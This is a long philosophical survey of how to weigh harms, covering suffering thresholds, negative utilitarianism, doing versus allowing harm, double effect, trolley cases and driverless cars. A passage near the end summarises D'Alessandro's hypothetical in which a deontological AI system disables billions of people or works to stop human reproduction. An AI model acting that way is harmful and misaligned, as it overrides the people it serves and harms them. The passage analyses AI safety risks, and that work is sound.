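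Small Steps is easiest to believe when we imagine gradually lowering a quantity such as the temperature of a hot object. *Clarifying lexical thresholds* (Vinding, 2020) describes a version that starts with a day of burning at 500°C, continues with ten days at 490°C, and ends with 10^45 days at 50°C. Vinding objects that temperature is a poor guide to suffering. Touching something very hot for a split second may not hurt at all, while a long time at 50°C would eventually become much worse than uncomfortable. The last outcome may therefore contain a lot of intense suffering.

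We can avoid that problem by increasing the number of people instead of the pain's duration, and by describing how the pain feels rather than what causes it. But then it is less obvious that suffering always changes gradually. Perhaps a slight increase in heat can turn pain a person can cope with into pain that overwhelms her.

### A threshold based on consent

Vinding discusses a view on which one instance of unbearable suffering is worse than any amount of bearable suffering. On this view, suffering is unbearable if it is so intense that the sufferer cannot consent to it. The threshold therefore depends on the sufferer's state of mind, not on a physical measure such as temperature. The same intensity of pain could be bearable for ten minutes and unbearable after an hour.

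Basing the threshold on whether the sufferer can still consent to the pain makes it less arbitrary than a point on a pain scale, but it also makes the ranking depend on people's endurance. If two patients feel equally intense pain and only one can still consent to hers, the other's suffering is lexically worse. Vinding considers this flexibility an advantage, but the more resilient patient might ask why her endurance should count against her.

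The threshold also leads to a hard choice. Suppose one patient's pain is barely too severe for her to consent to, while a million others have pain that is just bearable. If the line is sharp, her pain is worse than all of theirs combined, even though each of them feels almost as bad as she does, so Trade-Offs is false at that step.

Vinding replies that bearableness probably comes in degrees, so the threshold need not be sharp. Knutsson makes a similar point with baldness. Some people are bald and others are not, but no single hair makes the difference. This explains why nobody can say where the threshold is, but it doesn't help a doctor decide what to do about borderline pain. A defender of the threshold still has to deny that Trade-Offs holds at every step.

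### Lexical priority without an abrupt break

In *Lexical views without abrupt breaks*, Vinding (2020) uses a result by Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz to avoid a break between neighbouring steps. The result depends on a distinction between strong and weak inferiority. Torment is strongly inferior to toe stubs if any amount of torment, however small, is worse than any number of stubs, and weakly inferior if some amount of torment is worse than any number of stubs.

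To illustrate weak inferiority, suppose each minute of torment has a badness of 10, and n stubbed toes have a total badness of 25n/(n + 1,000). As n grows, the total for stubbed toes approaches 25 but never reaches it.

| Torment | Badness | Stubbed toes needed to be worse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10 | 667 |
| 2 minutes | 20 | 4,001 |
| 3 minutes | 30 | No number is enough |

A sequence of harms might run from one stubbed toe to one minute of torment, then two minutes, then three. Enough stubbed toes are worse than one minute of torment. Three separate one-minute torments are worse than a two-minute torment, and two of the two-minute torments are worse than a three-minute one. Enough instances of each harm are therefore worse than the next harm in the sequence, yet no number of stubbed toes is as bad as three minutes of torment.

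The sequence argument fails here because the exchange rates don't carry over to larger quantities. Although 667 stubs are worse than one minute of torment, three times as many stubs have a total badness of only about 16.7, well short of 30. This approach avoids an abrupt break, but each further victim counts for less, as in Steuwer's example of the disabilities. The first stub adds about 0.025 to the total, and the 4,001st about 0.001.

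There is also still a limit to what stubs can outweigh, since no number of them outweighs two and a half minutes of torment. Just below that limit, the number required is very large, about 149,000 stubs for two minutes and 29 seconds. A decision-maker near the limit would have to measure torment to the second to know whether the number of stubs mattered.

### Giving up transitivity

Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have argued that "worse than" is not transitive. If they are right, every step in the sequence can be true while the agony remains worse than 10^99 faint aches.

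The drawback is that the outcomes no longer form a ranking. Someone asked to choose the least bad of the 100 outcomes may find that each is worse than another on the list. Partial aggregation can also lead to circular choices, which its defenders explain by saying that a third option changes what the engineer owes the people at risk. It is harder to see how a third option could change how bad it is for thirty people to lose their legs.

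Accepting the sequence argument means accepting that enough mild discomfort could be worse than a full day of intense suffering. Vinding suggests that many people would find this even less plausible than the implications of rejecting the argument. He also questions the assumption that mild and extreme suffering belong on a single numerical scale. But the sequence argument does not need such a scale, since it requires only judgements about which of two neighbouring outcomes is worse.

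### Negative utilitarianism

The philosopher Karl Popper wrote that pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure, and that we should aim for the least avoidable suffering for all. In 1958 R. N. Smart named this idea negative utilitarianism and objected that its followers should want to destroy the world, since that would end all suffering. Toby Ord's *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013) distinguishes four forms and raises a separate objection to each.

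| Form | What it holds | Ord's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Only suffering counts | It makes no difference whether people without suffering live in bliss or have only the mildest pleasures |
| Lexical | Happiness counts, but no amount makes up for any suffering | People should give up a life of bliss to avoid one prick from a rose thorn |
| Lexical threshold | No amount of happiness makes up for some amount of suffering | There must be a strange break somewhere on the scale of suffering or happiness |
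| Weak | Suffering counts for more than happiness, at some rate of exchange | There is no obvious common scale on which to say that it counts for more |

Negative utilitarianism need not give extreme suffering priority over mild suffering. An absolute negative utilitarian who adds up suffering thinks that enough headaches are worse than a day of torture, just as a classical utilitarian does. If she cares only about felt suffering, she also thinks a death is bad only because of the suffering it causes. In the flood, she might consider a quick drowning less bad than a lost leg.

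Ord's objection to the threshold form is a version of the sequence argument. If each level of suffering is only finitely many times as bad as the next level down, then agony is only finitely many times as bad as a pinprick, and enough happiness can make up for it. He thinks avoiding this conclusion requires believing that a tiny increase in suffering can be infinitely worse, or that there is some small improvement that no amount of extra happiness could achieve. Knutsson answers that a defender of the threshold need not call anything "infinitely worse" and can simply say that some suffering is worse than any number of certain other things. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord’s “Why I’m Not a Negative Utilitarian”* adds that Ord assumes value can be represented by real numbers and added up, which already rules out lexical priority. This is a fair reply to Ord's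 wording, but Trade-Offs and Transitivity raise the same problem without mentioning infinity.

Another complaint in the critique is that Ord describes a blissful world whose people stand to lose something they already have. If nobody existed yet, and we could create either blissful people or people who are perfectly untroubled and miss nothing, choosing the untroubled people would no longer seem callous. This weakens the objection to absolute negative utilitarianism, though many people would still see some reason to prefer the bliss.

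Ord's main objection applies to all four forms. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness, with both measured by their effect on the person's own well-being. If suffering counts ten times as much morally, the trade scores 10 − 50 = −40, so a negative utilitarian must oppose it even though it benefits everyone.

The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that the units could instead measure how intense an experience feels. Suffering might then lower a person's well-being by more than equally intense happiness raises it, so the trade would not benefit anyone. The Center also points out that on Buddhist and Epicurean views of well-being, happiness cannot make up for suffering at all. People who exercise or work hard are often avoiding worse suffering later, so these everyday examples don't settle the dispute. But if someone understands both experiences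 and gladly accepts the trade, a negative utilitarian has to say either that this person is wrong about her own good or that what is good for her is morally bad.

Both replies to Ord also discuss the destruction of the world. Knutsson notes that classical utilitarianism faces a similar objection, since it implies that one should kill everyone if one could replace them with enough happier people. The Center for Reducing Suffering adds that one can give suffering special importance and still accept a moral ban on destroying the world. Anyone who does not judge acts by their consequences alone can give this answer.

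### Would you live every life?

Some recent defenders of a threshold argue that utilitarians don't have to believe happiness can always make up for suffering. Utilitarians can judge acts by their effects on well-being, count everyone equally and add up the results without giving each life a single number. They could give each life two numbers, one for catastrophic suffering and one for everything else, and compare the totals for catastrophic suffering first.

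One argument that some suffering is too severe to be outweighed involves a perfectly rational, self-interested person who will live through every life in the world. She is offered 70 years of the worst possible torture followed by as much bliss as she likes. Proponents conclude that if she would refuse however long the bliss lasted, no amount of bliss makes up for the torture. They add that the amount of bliss needed to make up for suffering may rise without limit as the suffering approaches the threshold where no amount is enough, so there need be no sudden jump.

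The thought experiment makes it hard to tell whether a huge amount of bliss could outweigh the suffering or no amount could. Most people who would refuse ten billion years of bliss would probably feel just as sure about refusing 10^100 years, so their confidence may only show that they cannot imagine such numbers. A threshold also creates a problem, even if the benefit needed to outweigh suffering rises smoothly with its severity. Suppose one person's suffering is just below the threshold, and making it very slightly worse would take her over but bring enormous benefits to everyone else. On the threshold view, that exchange would be wrong however great the benefits, which is hard to justify unless the small change in her pain makes a huge difference to what she experiences.

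### Mogensen's argument

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows how a belief about terrible and mildly bad lives can lead to the conclusion that happiness never makes up for some suffering. He calls a life negative if it is not worth living, and his argument compares populations rather than single experiences. It has five premises:

- Completeness: of any two populations, at least one is at least as good as the other.
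- Transitivity: as in the sequence argument, but for "at least as good as" instead of "worse than".
- Separability: adding the same people to two populations does not change which is better.
- Torture Premise: some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
- Always Outweighable: whatever good lives we add to a population, adding enough negative lives as well makes the outcome worse than adding nobody, even if those lives are only just negative.

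Suppose one tortured life were no worse than a trillion barely negative lives. By Separability and Transitivity, two tortured lives would then be no worse than two trillion barely negative ones, and so on, up to ten billion tortured lives being no worse than ten billion trillion barely negative ones. That contradicts the Torture Premise. The same reasoning works for any number in place of a trillion, so by Completeness one tortured life is worse than any number of barely negative lives.

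Next, suppose we add any number of blissful lives to the world. Always Outweighable implies that adding some number of barely negative lives along with them would make the world worse overall. One tortured life is worse than all those barely negative lives together, so replacing them with it makes the outcome worse still. Therefore no number of blissful lives can make up for one tortured life. This is the threshold form of negative utilitarianism, except that it concerns only which outcomes are better, not what anyone should do.

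The first stage also shows that if three minutes of torment are worse than any number of stubbed toes but one minute is not, as in Vinding's construction, then Separability, Completeness or Transitivity must fail. In the example with the formula, Separability fails.

Mogensen does not claim that we should accept the conclusion, which seems to imply that human extinction would be an improvement, since at least one future person will almost certainly have a terrible life. We could respond by setting the threshold so low that perhaps nobody will ever reach it, or by finding reasons to preserve humanity that do not depend on which populations are better. But he expects many people to reject one of the premises instead.

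He finds it hard to take giving up Transitivity seriously. Giving up Separability could make the value of having a child depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Giving up Completeness is more plausible, but it only weakens the conclusion to the claim that no number of blissful lives can make up for, say, ten billion tortured ones. One estimate puts the expected number of future people at 10^28, so ten billion tortured lives could be one in every 10^18.

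That leaves two main options. We could reject the Torture Premise and accept that enough barely negative lives are worse than ten billion lives of torture, which is much like the sequence argument's conclusion. Or we could reject Always Outweighable and hold that some lives are good enough to outweigh any number of barely negative ones.

Someone who rejects Always Outweighable could score each life with two numbers, the first for what matters deeply and the second for minor goods and bads. Let an excellent life be (1, 0), a tortured life (−1, 0) and a barely negative life (0, −1). We add up the scores and compare the first numbers, using the second only to break ties. One tortured life is then worse than a billion barely negative lives, because −1 is less than 0. But two excellent lives and one tortured life total (1, 0), which is better than adding nobody. The drawback is that one excellent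 life also makes up for a billion barely negative lives, even though none of those is worth living. Mogensen notes that this could greatly affect how we judge the actual world, since billions of farmed chickens may have barely negative lives.

Mogensen doubts that a story by Ursula K. Le Guin supports the threshold. In the story, the city of Omelas owes its happiness to the misery of one child locked in a cellar, and some citizens leave when they find out. Mogensen thinks readers sympathise with them because the city wrongs the child by using her. That does not imply that the city's happiness is worth less than her suffering. If the child lived far away and the city could help her only by giving up its happiness, he would not have the same reaction.

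### When every option carries a small risk

Lexical priority also causes problems when outcomes are uncertain. A simple way to represent it is to treat extreme harm as infinitely bad. Smith gives the example of a doctor who must choose between three medicines that all cure a fatal disease but have a 20%, a 1% and a one-in-100-million chance of killing the patient. Multiplying an infinite loss by any of these chances gives an infinite expected loss, so the three medicines count as equally bad, though the doctor should obviously choose the safest.

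We can correct this by using separate scales and comparing the chances of extreme harm first, so that we choose the safest medicine. But milder suffering then matters only when the chances of extreme suffering are exactly equal, and almost any two actions differ slightly in how likely they are to lead to extreme suffering somewhere. Suppose a health service can cure a million people's migraines, but delivering the tablets adds one in a trillion to the chance that somebody burns to death in a crash. If that is the only effect on extreme suffering, the service must leave the migraines untreated.

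Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers two ways to give extreme harm priority over any amount of lesser harm when outcomes are uncertain. If extreme harm has priority only when it is certain, the priority will almost never affect a decision, because almost nothing is certain. If it has priority only when its probability exceeds some limit, two actions that are acceptable separately can be unacceptable together. Suppose the limit is one in 1,000, and each of two independent programmes would cure many headaches at a risk of 0.6 in 1,000 that someone ends up in agony. Each programme is acceptable alone, but together they carry a risk of about 1.2 in 1,000, which exceeds the limit.

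Chad Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2018) argues that theories with lexical priority can still give satisfactory guidance. Smith builds on his proposal that we may ignore sufficiently small risks, but thinks we should decide which risks to ignore by how abnormal the outcome would be rather than how probable it is. A limit based on probability alone is dangerous when many people make the same choice. If a doctor may ignore a one-in-100-million chance that a medicine will kill her patient, and a billion patients take it, it will kill about ten of them.

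## Does it matter whether the harm is done or merely allowed?

Ranking harms by severity leaves out how they come about. Someone who drowns because the engineer opened a gate loses no more than someone who drowns because the engineer sent no boat, yet many people think the first death is much harder to justify. Philosophers have tried to explain this by distinguishing doing harm from allowing it, and harming someone as a means from harming them as a side effect. If either distinction matters morally, the engineer may have to reject the option with the least total harm.

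### Doing and allowing

Philosophers test whether a distinction matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that respect. In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard imagines that a poisonous snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he gets to hospital quickly. In one case, a boulder blocks the road, and Bob can clear it only by pushing it down a slope, where it will crush Victor. In the other, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor, and Bob could stop it with his car but would then reach the hospital too late. Both men's lives are at stake in each case, but intuitively Bob may drive past the rolling boulder and may not push the stationary one.

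James Rachels argued that killing is in itself no worse than letting die by comparing two cases. In the first, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. In the second, Jones plans to do the same to his own cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him to drown. Rachels thought that Jones behaves no better than Smith.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes several replies. Frances Kamm thinks that if killing one of the men would somehow bring the boy back to life, we could kill Smith but not Jones. Warren Quinn argues that the distinction concerns how much it takes to justify an act, not how bad an unjustified act is. The police need less justification than a neighbour to enter your home without permission, but an unjustified police break-in is, if anything, worse. Smith and Jones may be equally wicked because neither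 has any excuse, whereas Bob has a reason that is good enough to justify allowing a death but not causing one.

It is harder to say what counts as doing harm. Philippa Foot thought that we do harm if we start a harmful sequence or keep it going when it would have stopped, and merely allow harm if we remove a barrier to it or fail to step in. If the engineer leaves both gates closed, she fails to step in, so she allows the northerners to lose their legs. Opening the east gate could count as doing or allowing. Perhaps she removes a barrier that was holding the river back, which Foot counts as allowing. Or perhaps she redirects a flood that was heading north, which looks like starting a harmful sequence.

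Woollard revises Foot's account so that removing a barrier can count as doing harm if the barrier belongs to the victim. If the easterners built the gate to protect themselves, the engineer who opens it does them harm. If they just happened to live behind somebody else's wall, the owner who takes it down may only be allowing harm. Flood defences normally exist to protect the people behind them, so it seems the engineer would kill the easterner.

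Jonathan Bennett suggested counting alternatives instead. Almost anything the engineer could do, apart from opening the east gate, would leave the easterner alive, so if she opens it, Bennett calls her connection to his death positive. Almost anything she could do would leave the northerners to the flood, so her connection to their injuries is negative. On Bennett's account, the number of alternatives doesn't matter morally, and it is hard to see why it should.

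But Bennett's test gives strange results. Suppose dust will complete a circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill, but only if Henry keeps perfectly still. Almost anything Henry could do would save Bill, so on Bennett's test staying still is like killing him, though it seems to be a way of letting him die. This suggests that the test measures something other than the distinction people care about.

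### The switch, the footbridge and the surgeon

Foot compared the driver of a runaway trolley, who can steer away from five people and into one, with a judge who can stop a riot from killing five people only by having an innocent man executed. She thought the driver may steer but the judge may not frame the man. She argued that the driver will kill someone whatever he does, whereas the judge must choose between killing one person and letting five die.

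Judith Jarvis Thomson then replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch. A bystander who does nothing kills nobody, yet most people think he may turn the trolley towards the one person. Foot's explanation doesn't account for this. In 2008 Thomson changed her mind and argued that the bystander may not turn the trolley. Few bystanders would turn it on themselves if they could, she argued, so they are not entitled to sacrifice a stranger, just as they may not steal a wallet to give to charity. Fitzpatrick replies that we cannot be morally required to sacrifice our own lives, but we still have a strong reason to reduce the number of deaths.

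Even if the bystander may turn the trolley, doing harm may still be worse than allowing it. Kamm imagines a case with five people on each track. The bystander clearly must not turn the trolley, but if killing were no worse than letting die, it would make no difference whether he did. Likewise, if opening the east gate would make thirty easterners lose a leg each, the engineer should leave it closed, even though the total harm is the same either way.

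Many philosophers use the distinction between means and side effects to explain why people accept turning the switch but reject other killings. In one case, a man on a footbridge over the track is large enough to stop the trolley if someone pushes him in front of it. Most people think it would be wrong to push him, though this also kills one person to save five. The death at the switch is a side effect, because turning the trolley would save the five even if the side track were empty. Pushing the man uses him as a means, because there would be no way to stop the trolley without him. The surgeon also needs the healthy patient, since without him there would be no organs to transplant.

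One bomber destroys a weapons factory, knowing that the blast will kill some civilians nearby. Another kills the same number of civilians to demoralise the enemy. Both do harm rather than allow it, but only the second needs the civilians to die to achieve his aim.

The two distinctions can combine in any way:

| | Harm as a side effect | Harm as a means |
|---|---|---|
| Doing | A bystander turns the trolley from five people towards one | A surgeon kills a healthy patient to give his organs to five others |
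| Allowing | A doctor gives her only dose to five patients who need a fifth each, and a sixth patient dies | A doctor withholds a drug from a dying patient so that she can use his organs to save five others |

Many people accept both cases in the left-hand column and neither in the right. The doctor who withholds the drug doesn't kill anyone, so they must object to her because she uses the patient's death.

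### Double effect

The doctrine of double effect turns the difference between means and side effects into a rule. PhilPapers' *The Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. According to The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, someone may cause a harm she foresees if she meets four conditions:

1. Her final end is morally justified.
2. Her means are morally justified.
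3. She does not intend the harm.
4. The good she is aiming at is in proportion to the harm.

People intend the means they choose as well as their final ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* notes that in traditional Catholic applications, the ban on killing an innocent person to achieve a good end is absolute.

One way to tell whether a harm is a means is to ask whether the plan would still work if the victim were somewhere else. If the easterner were away, opening the east gate would still save the northerners' legs, so his death is a side effect, as are the headaches in the south. But suppose the gates are locked, and the man with the key will hand it over only if the engineer kills his rival. She would then need the rival's death, so the doctrine forbids killing him.

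If the gates work, the answer depends on whether the harm is proportionate. An engineer who adds up harms will say that 300 justifies 100 at the east gate but not 1,000 at the south. One who compares only the worst harm to any individual will say that saving legs justifies headaches but not a death. The doctrine therefore cannot replace a rule for weighing harms, because its fourth condition relies on one.

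The third condition is also easy to evade. Someone who pushes the man off the footbridge could say that she intended only to stop the trolley with his body and would be glad if he survived. Defenders can reply that it is wrong to use a person in a way that seriously harms him without his consent, whether or not his death is part of the plan. This fits the thought behind the doctrine better, since people object to treating someone as a tool.

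It also avoids making too much depend on what the agent is thinking. Suppose two pilots bomb the same factory with the same results, but only one is pleased that civilians die. Thomson and Scanlon argue that a bad intention reflects badly on the pilot but does not make a permissible raid impermissible.

### Whose body is it?

Examples can show what people believe about killing, but not whether those beliefs are right. In *Of trolleys and self-driving cars*, Königs distinguishes optimists, who think our reactions to trolley cases reflect morally relevant differences between the cases, from pessimists, who deny this. We need a reason to think those differences matter before we can side with the optimists.

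Quinn argues that rights against interference must take precedence over rights to aid because people's bodies belong to them. If others may injure or kill someone whenever they stand to gain more than he loses, he has no real say over what happens to his body. It belongs to the community, which can use it wherever it does the most good.

Frances Howard-Snyder objects that this doesn't explain why rights against interference should take priority. Giving priority to rights over the upper half of the body would also let some people's wishes override others' needs. Woollard answers that owning something takes two kinds of protection. A laptop isn't really mine if anyone may borrow it at any time, or if I have to type strangers' essays on it whenever that would help them more than it burdens me. A constraint against doing harm keeps others from intruding on what is mine, and a permission to allow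 harm means I don't have to use it for them. Favouring the upper half of the body would provide neither protection. Woollard treats both protections as strong but not absolute, because a thing can still be mine if others may occasionally use it in an emergency.

The argument helps the easterner more than it helps the engineer. Opening a gate requires no sacrifice from her, and the gates are presumably not her property, so she cannot claim that saving the northerners would take over her life. If she may let them lose their legs, it is because the easterner has a right not to be drowned by her.

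### The survival lottery

In 1975 the philosopher John Harris described a world in which transplants always work. Whenever one healthy person's organs could save two or more dying patients, a computer picks a healthy person at random, and doctors kill that person and give the organs to the patients. Harris argued that if killing is no worse than letting die, we should adopt this lottery.

Suppose that 50 people in every million die each year because they can't get an organ, and that each donor can save five patients. A lottery that selected people to be killed for their organs would then kill 10 people to save 50. Everyone's yearly risk of dying from either a lack of organs or the lottery would fall from 50 in a million to 10 in a million. Everyone in the lottery would therefore get a better chance of a long life, whereas a passer-by killed by a surgeon gets nothing in return.

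There are practical objections to the lottery, such as that people might take less care of their health or live in fear of the draw, but most people would be appalled even if neither happened. Quinn could object that the lottery turns everyone's body into public property. This is a good objection to a compulsory lottery, but a much weaker one to a voluntary lottery, because choosing to take a risk with your body is a way of exercising control over it. The hard question would then be whether a member could change her mind after the computer had drawn her number.

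### Killing once to prevent several killings

Suppose five surgeons are each about to kill a healthy patient for his organs, and a sixth can stop them only by killing a healthy patient herself. She may not do this under a moral constraint against killing. But if killing people for their organs is so terrible, it is odd that she must allow five such killings rather than commit one. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology.

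According to D'Alessandro's *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (2024), the most popular answer is that constraints are agent-relative, meaning that they forbid each surgeon to kill rather than requiring everyone to minimise killings. D'Alessandro also quotes Chappell's complaint that someone who sees no reason to prefer a world with fewer breaches doesn't seem to think the constraint matters much. But the sixth surgeon could accept that there is such a reason and still deny that it permits her to kill.

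Agent-relativity is less helpful when the same person would commit all the killings. Suppose a doctor has poisoned five patients, regrets it, and can make an antidote only from the organs of a sixth. She will have killed five people if she does nothing, but only one if she kills the sixth. D'Alessandro cites several philosophers who think we should violate a few people's rights if we would otherwise go on to violate more. But it is hard to believe that the sixth patient has less protection from her than from a doctor who never poisoned anyone.

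*Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh 2025) mentions a related difficulty that Hanna raised. Letting your own earlier act kill someone is worse than merely allowing a death, but promising explanations of why it is worse seem to imply that it is as bad as killing the person now. This problem would arise in the engineer's case if she had sent the river north herself that morning.

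Kamm focuses on the victims instead of the agent. If it were permissible to kill one patient to prevent five killings, then everybody, including the five, would be someone whom others may kill for a good enough cause. If killing the one is forbidden, the five die, but their killers wrong them. One could reply that most people would rather be safe than have high moral status. The status that makes it harder to justify sacrificing people also makes them less worth saving, since others may do less on their behalf.

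### When enough is at stake

Kant thought that some duties have no exceptions. On a strict view of this kind, it is wrong to kill one innocent person even to save a million. Many deontologists avoid this conclusion by adopting threshold deontology, under which a constraint holds only until the consequences of keeping it become bad enough. D'Alessandro describes a related view, moderate deontology, in which reasons against harming are much stronger than reasons for benefiting, but not infinitely stronger.

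Suppose the engineer counts harm she does ten times as heavily as harm she prevents. The easterner's death then counts as 1,000 and the northerners' lost legs still count as 300, so she keeps the east gate closed. If 101 northerners were about to lose a leg, their total would be 1,010 and she would open the gate.

Critics say that any threshold is arbitrary. If we may kill one person to save 1,000 but not to save 999, what is special about the thousandth? On the weighted version, the thousandth life counts the same as any other, but adding it makes the total large enough to outweigh the killing. There is still no argument for a weight of exactly ten, but utilitarians can't say exactly how many headaches are as bad as a lost leg either. This vagueness is a problem for anyone who weighs harms, not just for deontologists.

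Larry Alexander describes a more troubling case. Suppose killing one person is permissible only if it saves at least 1,000. If 999 people are in danger, a rescuer could drag one more person into danger and then claim permission to kill somebody to save all 1,000. Weighting harms does not prevent this, because killing still becomes permissible at some number. A defender would have to refuse to count people whom the rescuer endangered in order to reach the threshold. That seems reasonable, but it means that whether the constraint can be overridden depends on more than the size of the disaster.

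### Can a baseline do the work of a constraint?

Beckers and colleagues try to reach the deontologist's verdict on organ harvesting without a constraint, by taking each person's current state of health as the default. They argue that killing Billy, the healthy man, then harms him, while leaving him alone harms nobody.

The answer depends on what "current state of health" means for dying patients. Suppose full health has a utility of 1, the patients' present illness 0.4 and death 0, and that a transplant restores full health.

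| Default for each patient | Harm if the surgeon kills Billy | Harm if she does not |
|---|---|---|
| Staying as ill as now (0.4) | 1 | 5 × 0.4 = 2 |
| Dying of the illness (0) | 1 | 0 |
| Being cured (1) | 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 |

Only the middle row gives the answer Beckers and colleagues want, so the default has to be that the illness runs its course. But this default is much like the no-treatment default they rejected for the disease with two treatments. They could say that patients are entitled to an effective drug but not to Billy's liver. This is surely right, but then someone has to settle what the surgeon may take from Billy before choosing the baseline.

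The method also gives the same answer in the footbridge and switch cases. The man on the bridge and the five people on the track are all healthy, so pushing him counts as 1 unit of harm and leaving him alone counts as 5. The method's penalty for harm concentrated on one person would not help, because each of the five could count as a protected group too. When every policy harms some such group, by the paper's own account, the decision-maker goes back to adding up the harms. She would also have to kill one healthy patient to prevent five similar killings, which a constraint against killing forbids.

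### Machines that harm

When a driverless car hits a pedestrian, no driver does the harm. Quinn thinks people can do harm through objects. In one of his cases, someone travelling by train to rescue five people sees a man on the track and chooses not to pull the emergency cord. Quinn says the passenger kills the man because he controls the train and wants it to keep going. Woollard thinks control and intention are neither enough nor necessary for doing harm. Someone who lets a log roll into his enemy intends the injury but only allows it. A driver who freezes as her car skids into a pedestrian does harm without intending anything.

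Nobody has quite the same relationship to a driverless car as a driver has to an ordinary one. Talbot and colleagues, whom Woollard discusses, hold that such machines are not agents, so only the results of their behaviour can be good or bad. Although this might suggest building the machines to minimise harm, Talbot and colleagues add that designing a machine to kill someone is hard to see as less wrong than killing her yourself. Christian List thinks machines could one day be morally responsible agents, in which case constraints would apply to them directly.

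Woollard suspects that there may be no single correct answer until people adopt conventions about whose act a driverless car's behaviour counts as. Once they do, the constraint on doing harm will really apply to driverless cars, as it does to conventional ones. Whatever the conventions, Woollard rejects the easy solution of exempting driverless cars from it.

Whether a part of human morality applies to self-driving cars depends on the reason for it. A pedestrian's body belongs to her whether a person or software is driving, so her protection against being harmed should still apply. A human driver may refuse to steer off a cliff to save two strangers because it is her life, but a self-driving car has no life of its own to protect, so any permission for it to allow harm must come from its passenger. A government that owes equal concern to everyone on the road might not be free to let cars favour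 their passengers as much as people favour themselves.

If pushing the man off the footbridge is wrong because of the attitude it expresses, a robot with no attitudes might be permitted to push him, and people could escape a constraint by building something to break it for them. This is a good reason to think the wrong lies mainly in what happens to the man, who is used as a tool for other people's rescue whether a person or a robot pushes him.

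Programmers can build a version of double effect into software, since a program can check whether harming someone is a necessary step in a plan without having intentions of its own. Few have tried. *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2022), a review of 60 papers, lists three applied frameworks that use double effect.

A machine that obeyed deontological rules would not necessarily be safe. D'Alessandro shows how moderate deontology could lead a powerful system to oppose human reproduction:

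1. Creating a person causes her pains, which are harms, and pleasures, which are benefits.
2. Causing harm is impermissible unless the benefits are dramatically greater.
3. In a typical life, the benefits are not dramatically greater.
4. So it is impermissible to create people.

If the system simply followed a rule against killing, it would leave existing people alone. But it might instead try to minimise how often it would break the rule in future. If it expected people to use it to create 10^23 new beings, disabling ten billion people now could seem the lesser wrong. Even a system that would never break a rule might try to persuade everyone to stop having children.

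Few deontologists would accept the second premise in this form, because parents and doctors often cause a child pain for a benefit that is only moderately greater. But the argument could be dangerous even if it is unsound. People usually take a monstrous conclusion as a sign that they have misstated a principle, and D'Alessandro argues that we cannot rely on a machine to do the same. Adding an absolute ban on catastrophic acts raises the same problem with tiny risks as lexical priority, so it is not a simple remedy.

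### What the victims are still owed

Suppose enough northerners are in danger to justify the engineer in opening the east gate. The easterner still had a right not to be drowned. Philosophers who follow Thomson say the engineer infringes this right, meaning she acts against it, but does not violate it, because violating a right means infringing it without justification. In an example of Joel Feinberg's, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. He does nothing wrong, but he still owes the owner for the furniture.

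By the same reasoning, the easterner's family has a claim to compensation. The engineer did her duty, so it would be unfair to make her pay. The northerners who kept their legs, or the public as a whole, are better placed to do so. If she had kept the gates closed, the northerners might have needed help just as badly, but she would not have infringed their right against harm. A utilitarian would compensate whoever would benefit most and see no difference in principle between the two groups.

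Money cannot bring the easterner back, so the engineer may feel that she has not put things right even after a generous settlement. Philosophers call what remains "moral residue". Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would try to console him, but we would think less of him if he shrugged it off as a bystander might. The engineer chose to drown someone, so she has even more reason to face his family and explain herself. Her distress does not prove that she infringed a right, however, because a doctor with one dose and two dying patients may be haunted by the one she could not treat, even though she infringed no right.

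A machine cannot be sorry, and there may be no person to blame for what it did. Some philosophers, including Robert Sparrow, see this responsibility gap as an objection to autonomous weapons. The gap matters less for compensation, because an owner, a manufacturer or a public fund can pay without being at fault. If driverless cars killed far fewer people than human drivers do, it would be perverse to reject them so that victims had someone to blame. But some of the people they killed would have been safe among human drivers, and their families could fairly expect compensation from a public that was better off for the change.

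## How should a risk of harm be weighed against a certain harm?

A government that allows driverless cars onto the road can estimate how many people they will kill, but not which people. Most public decisions are like this. To make them, we need a way to compare a small chance of death for many people with certain death for a few.

Suppose a health official can afford only one of two things. She can pay for an operation for Ruth, who will certainly die without it, or she can clean up a pollutant that gives each of a million people an independent 1-in-100,000 risk of death. The clean-up would remove the risk completely, so it would prevent 10 deaths on average. Without the clean-up, the chance that nobody in the million dies from the pollutant is 0.99999^1,000,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

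If the official adds up expected harm, she pays for the clean-up, because ten expected deaths are worse than one. If she compares individual people's claims, she first has to decide how strong a claim each of the million people has.

### Prospects and outcomes

In ex ante reasoning, each person's claim depends on their prospects before the outcome is known, so the harm they face is discounted by its probability. If a death counts as 100, as it did in the flood, Ruth has a claim of 100 and each of the million has a claim of 0.001, the same as for a day's headache. An official who follows minimax therefore saves Ruth. So does one who follows Voorhoeve's version of partial aggregation, if she treats the million's claims as irrelevant, as she would treat headaches. She would still save Ruth if a billion people faced the same risk and 10,000 of them were likely to die.

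Ex post reasoning is based on the harms people actually end up with. The official doesn't know who will die, but she can be almost sure that several people will. She therefore compares Ruth's death with about ten others and pays for the clean-up.

The best argument for ex ante reasoning is that it lets us justify a policy to each person it affects. Francis describes a standard example in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (2024). A vaccine would protect a hundred million children from a serious but non-fatal disease, at a one-in-a-million risk of death for each child. If the disease is bad enough, the vaccine is a good bet for every child. But about a hundred children will die, so someone who compares outcomes may have to forbid it. Defenders of ex post reasoning can reply that the vaccine turned out to be against the interests of the children it killed, and that their actual interests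 matter more than their prospects. Francis finds this objection persuasive but not decisive.

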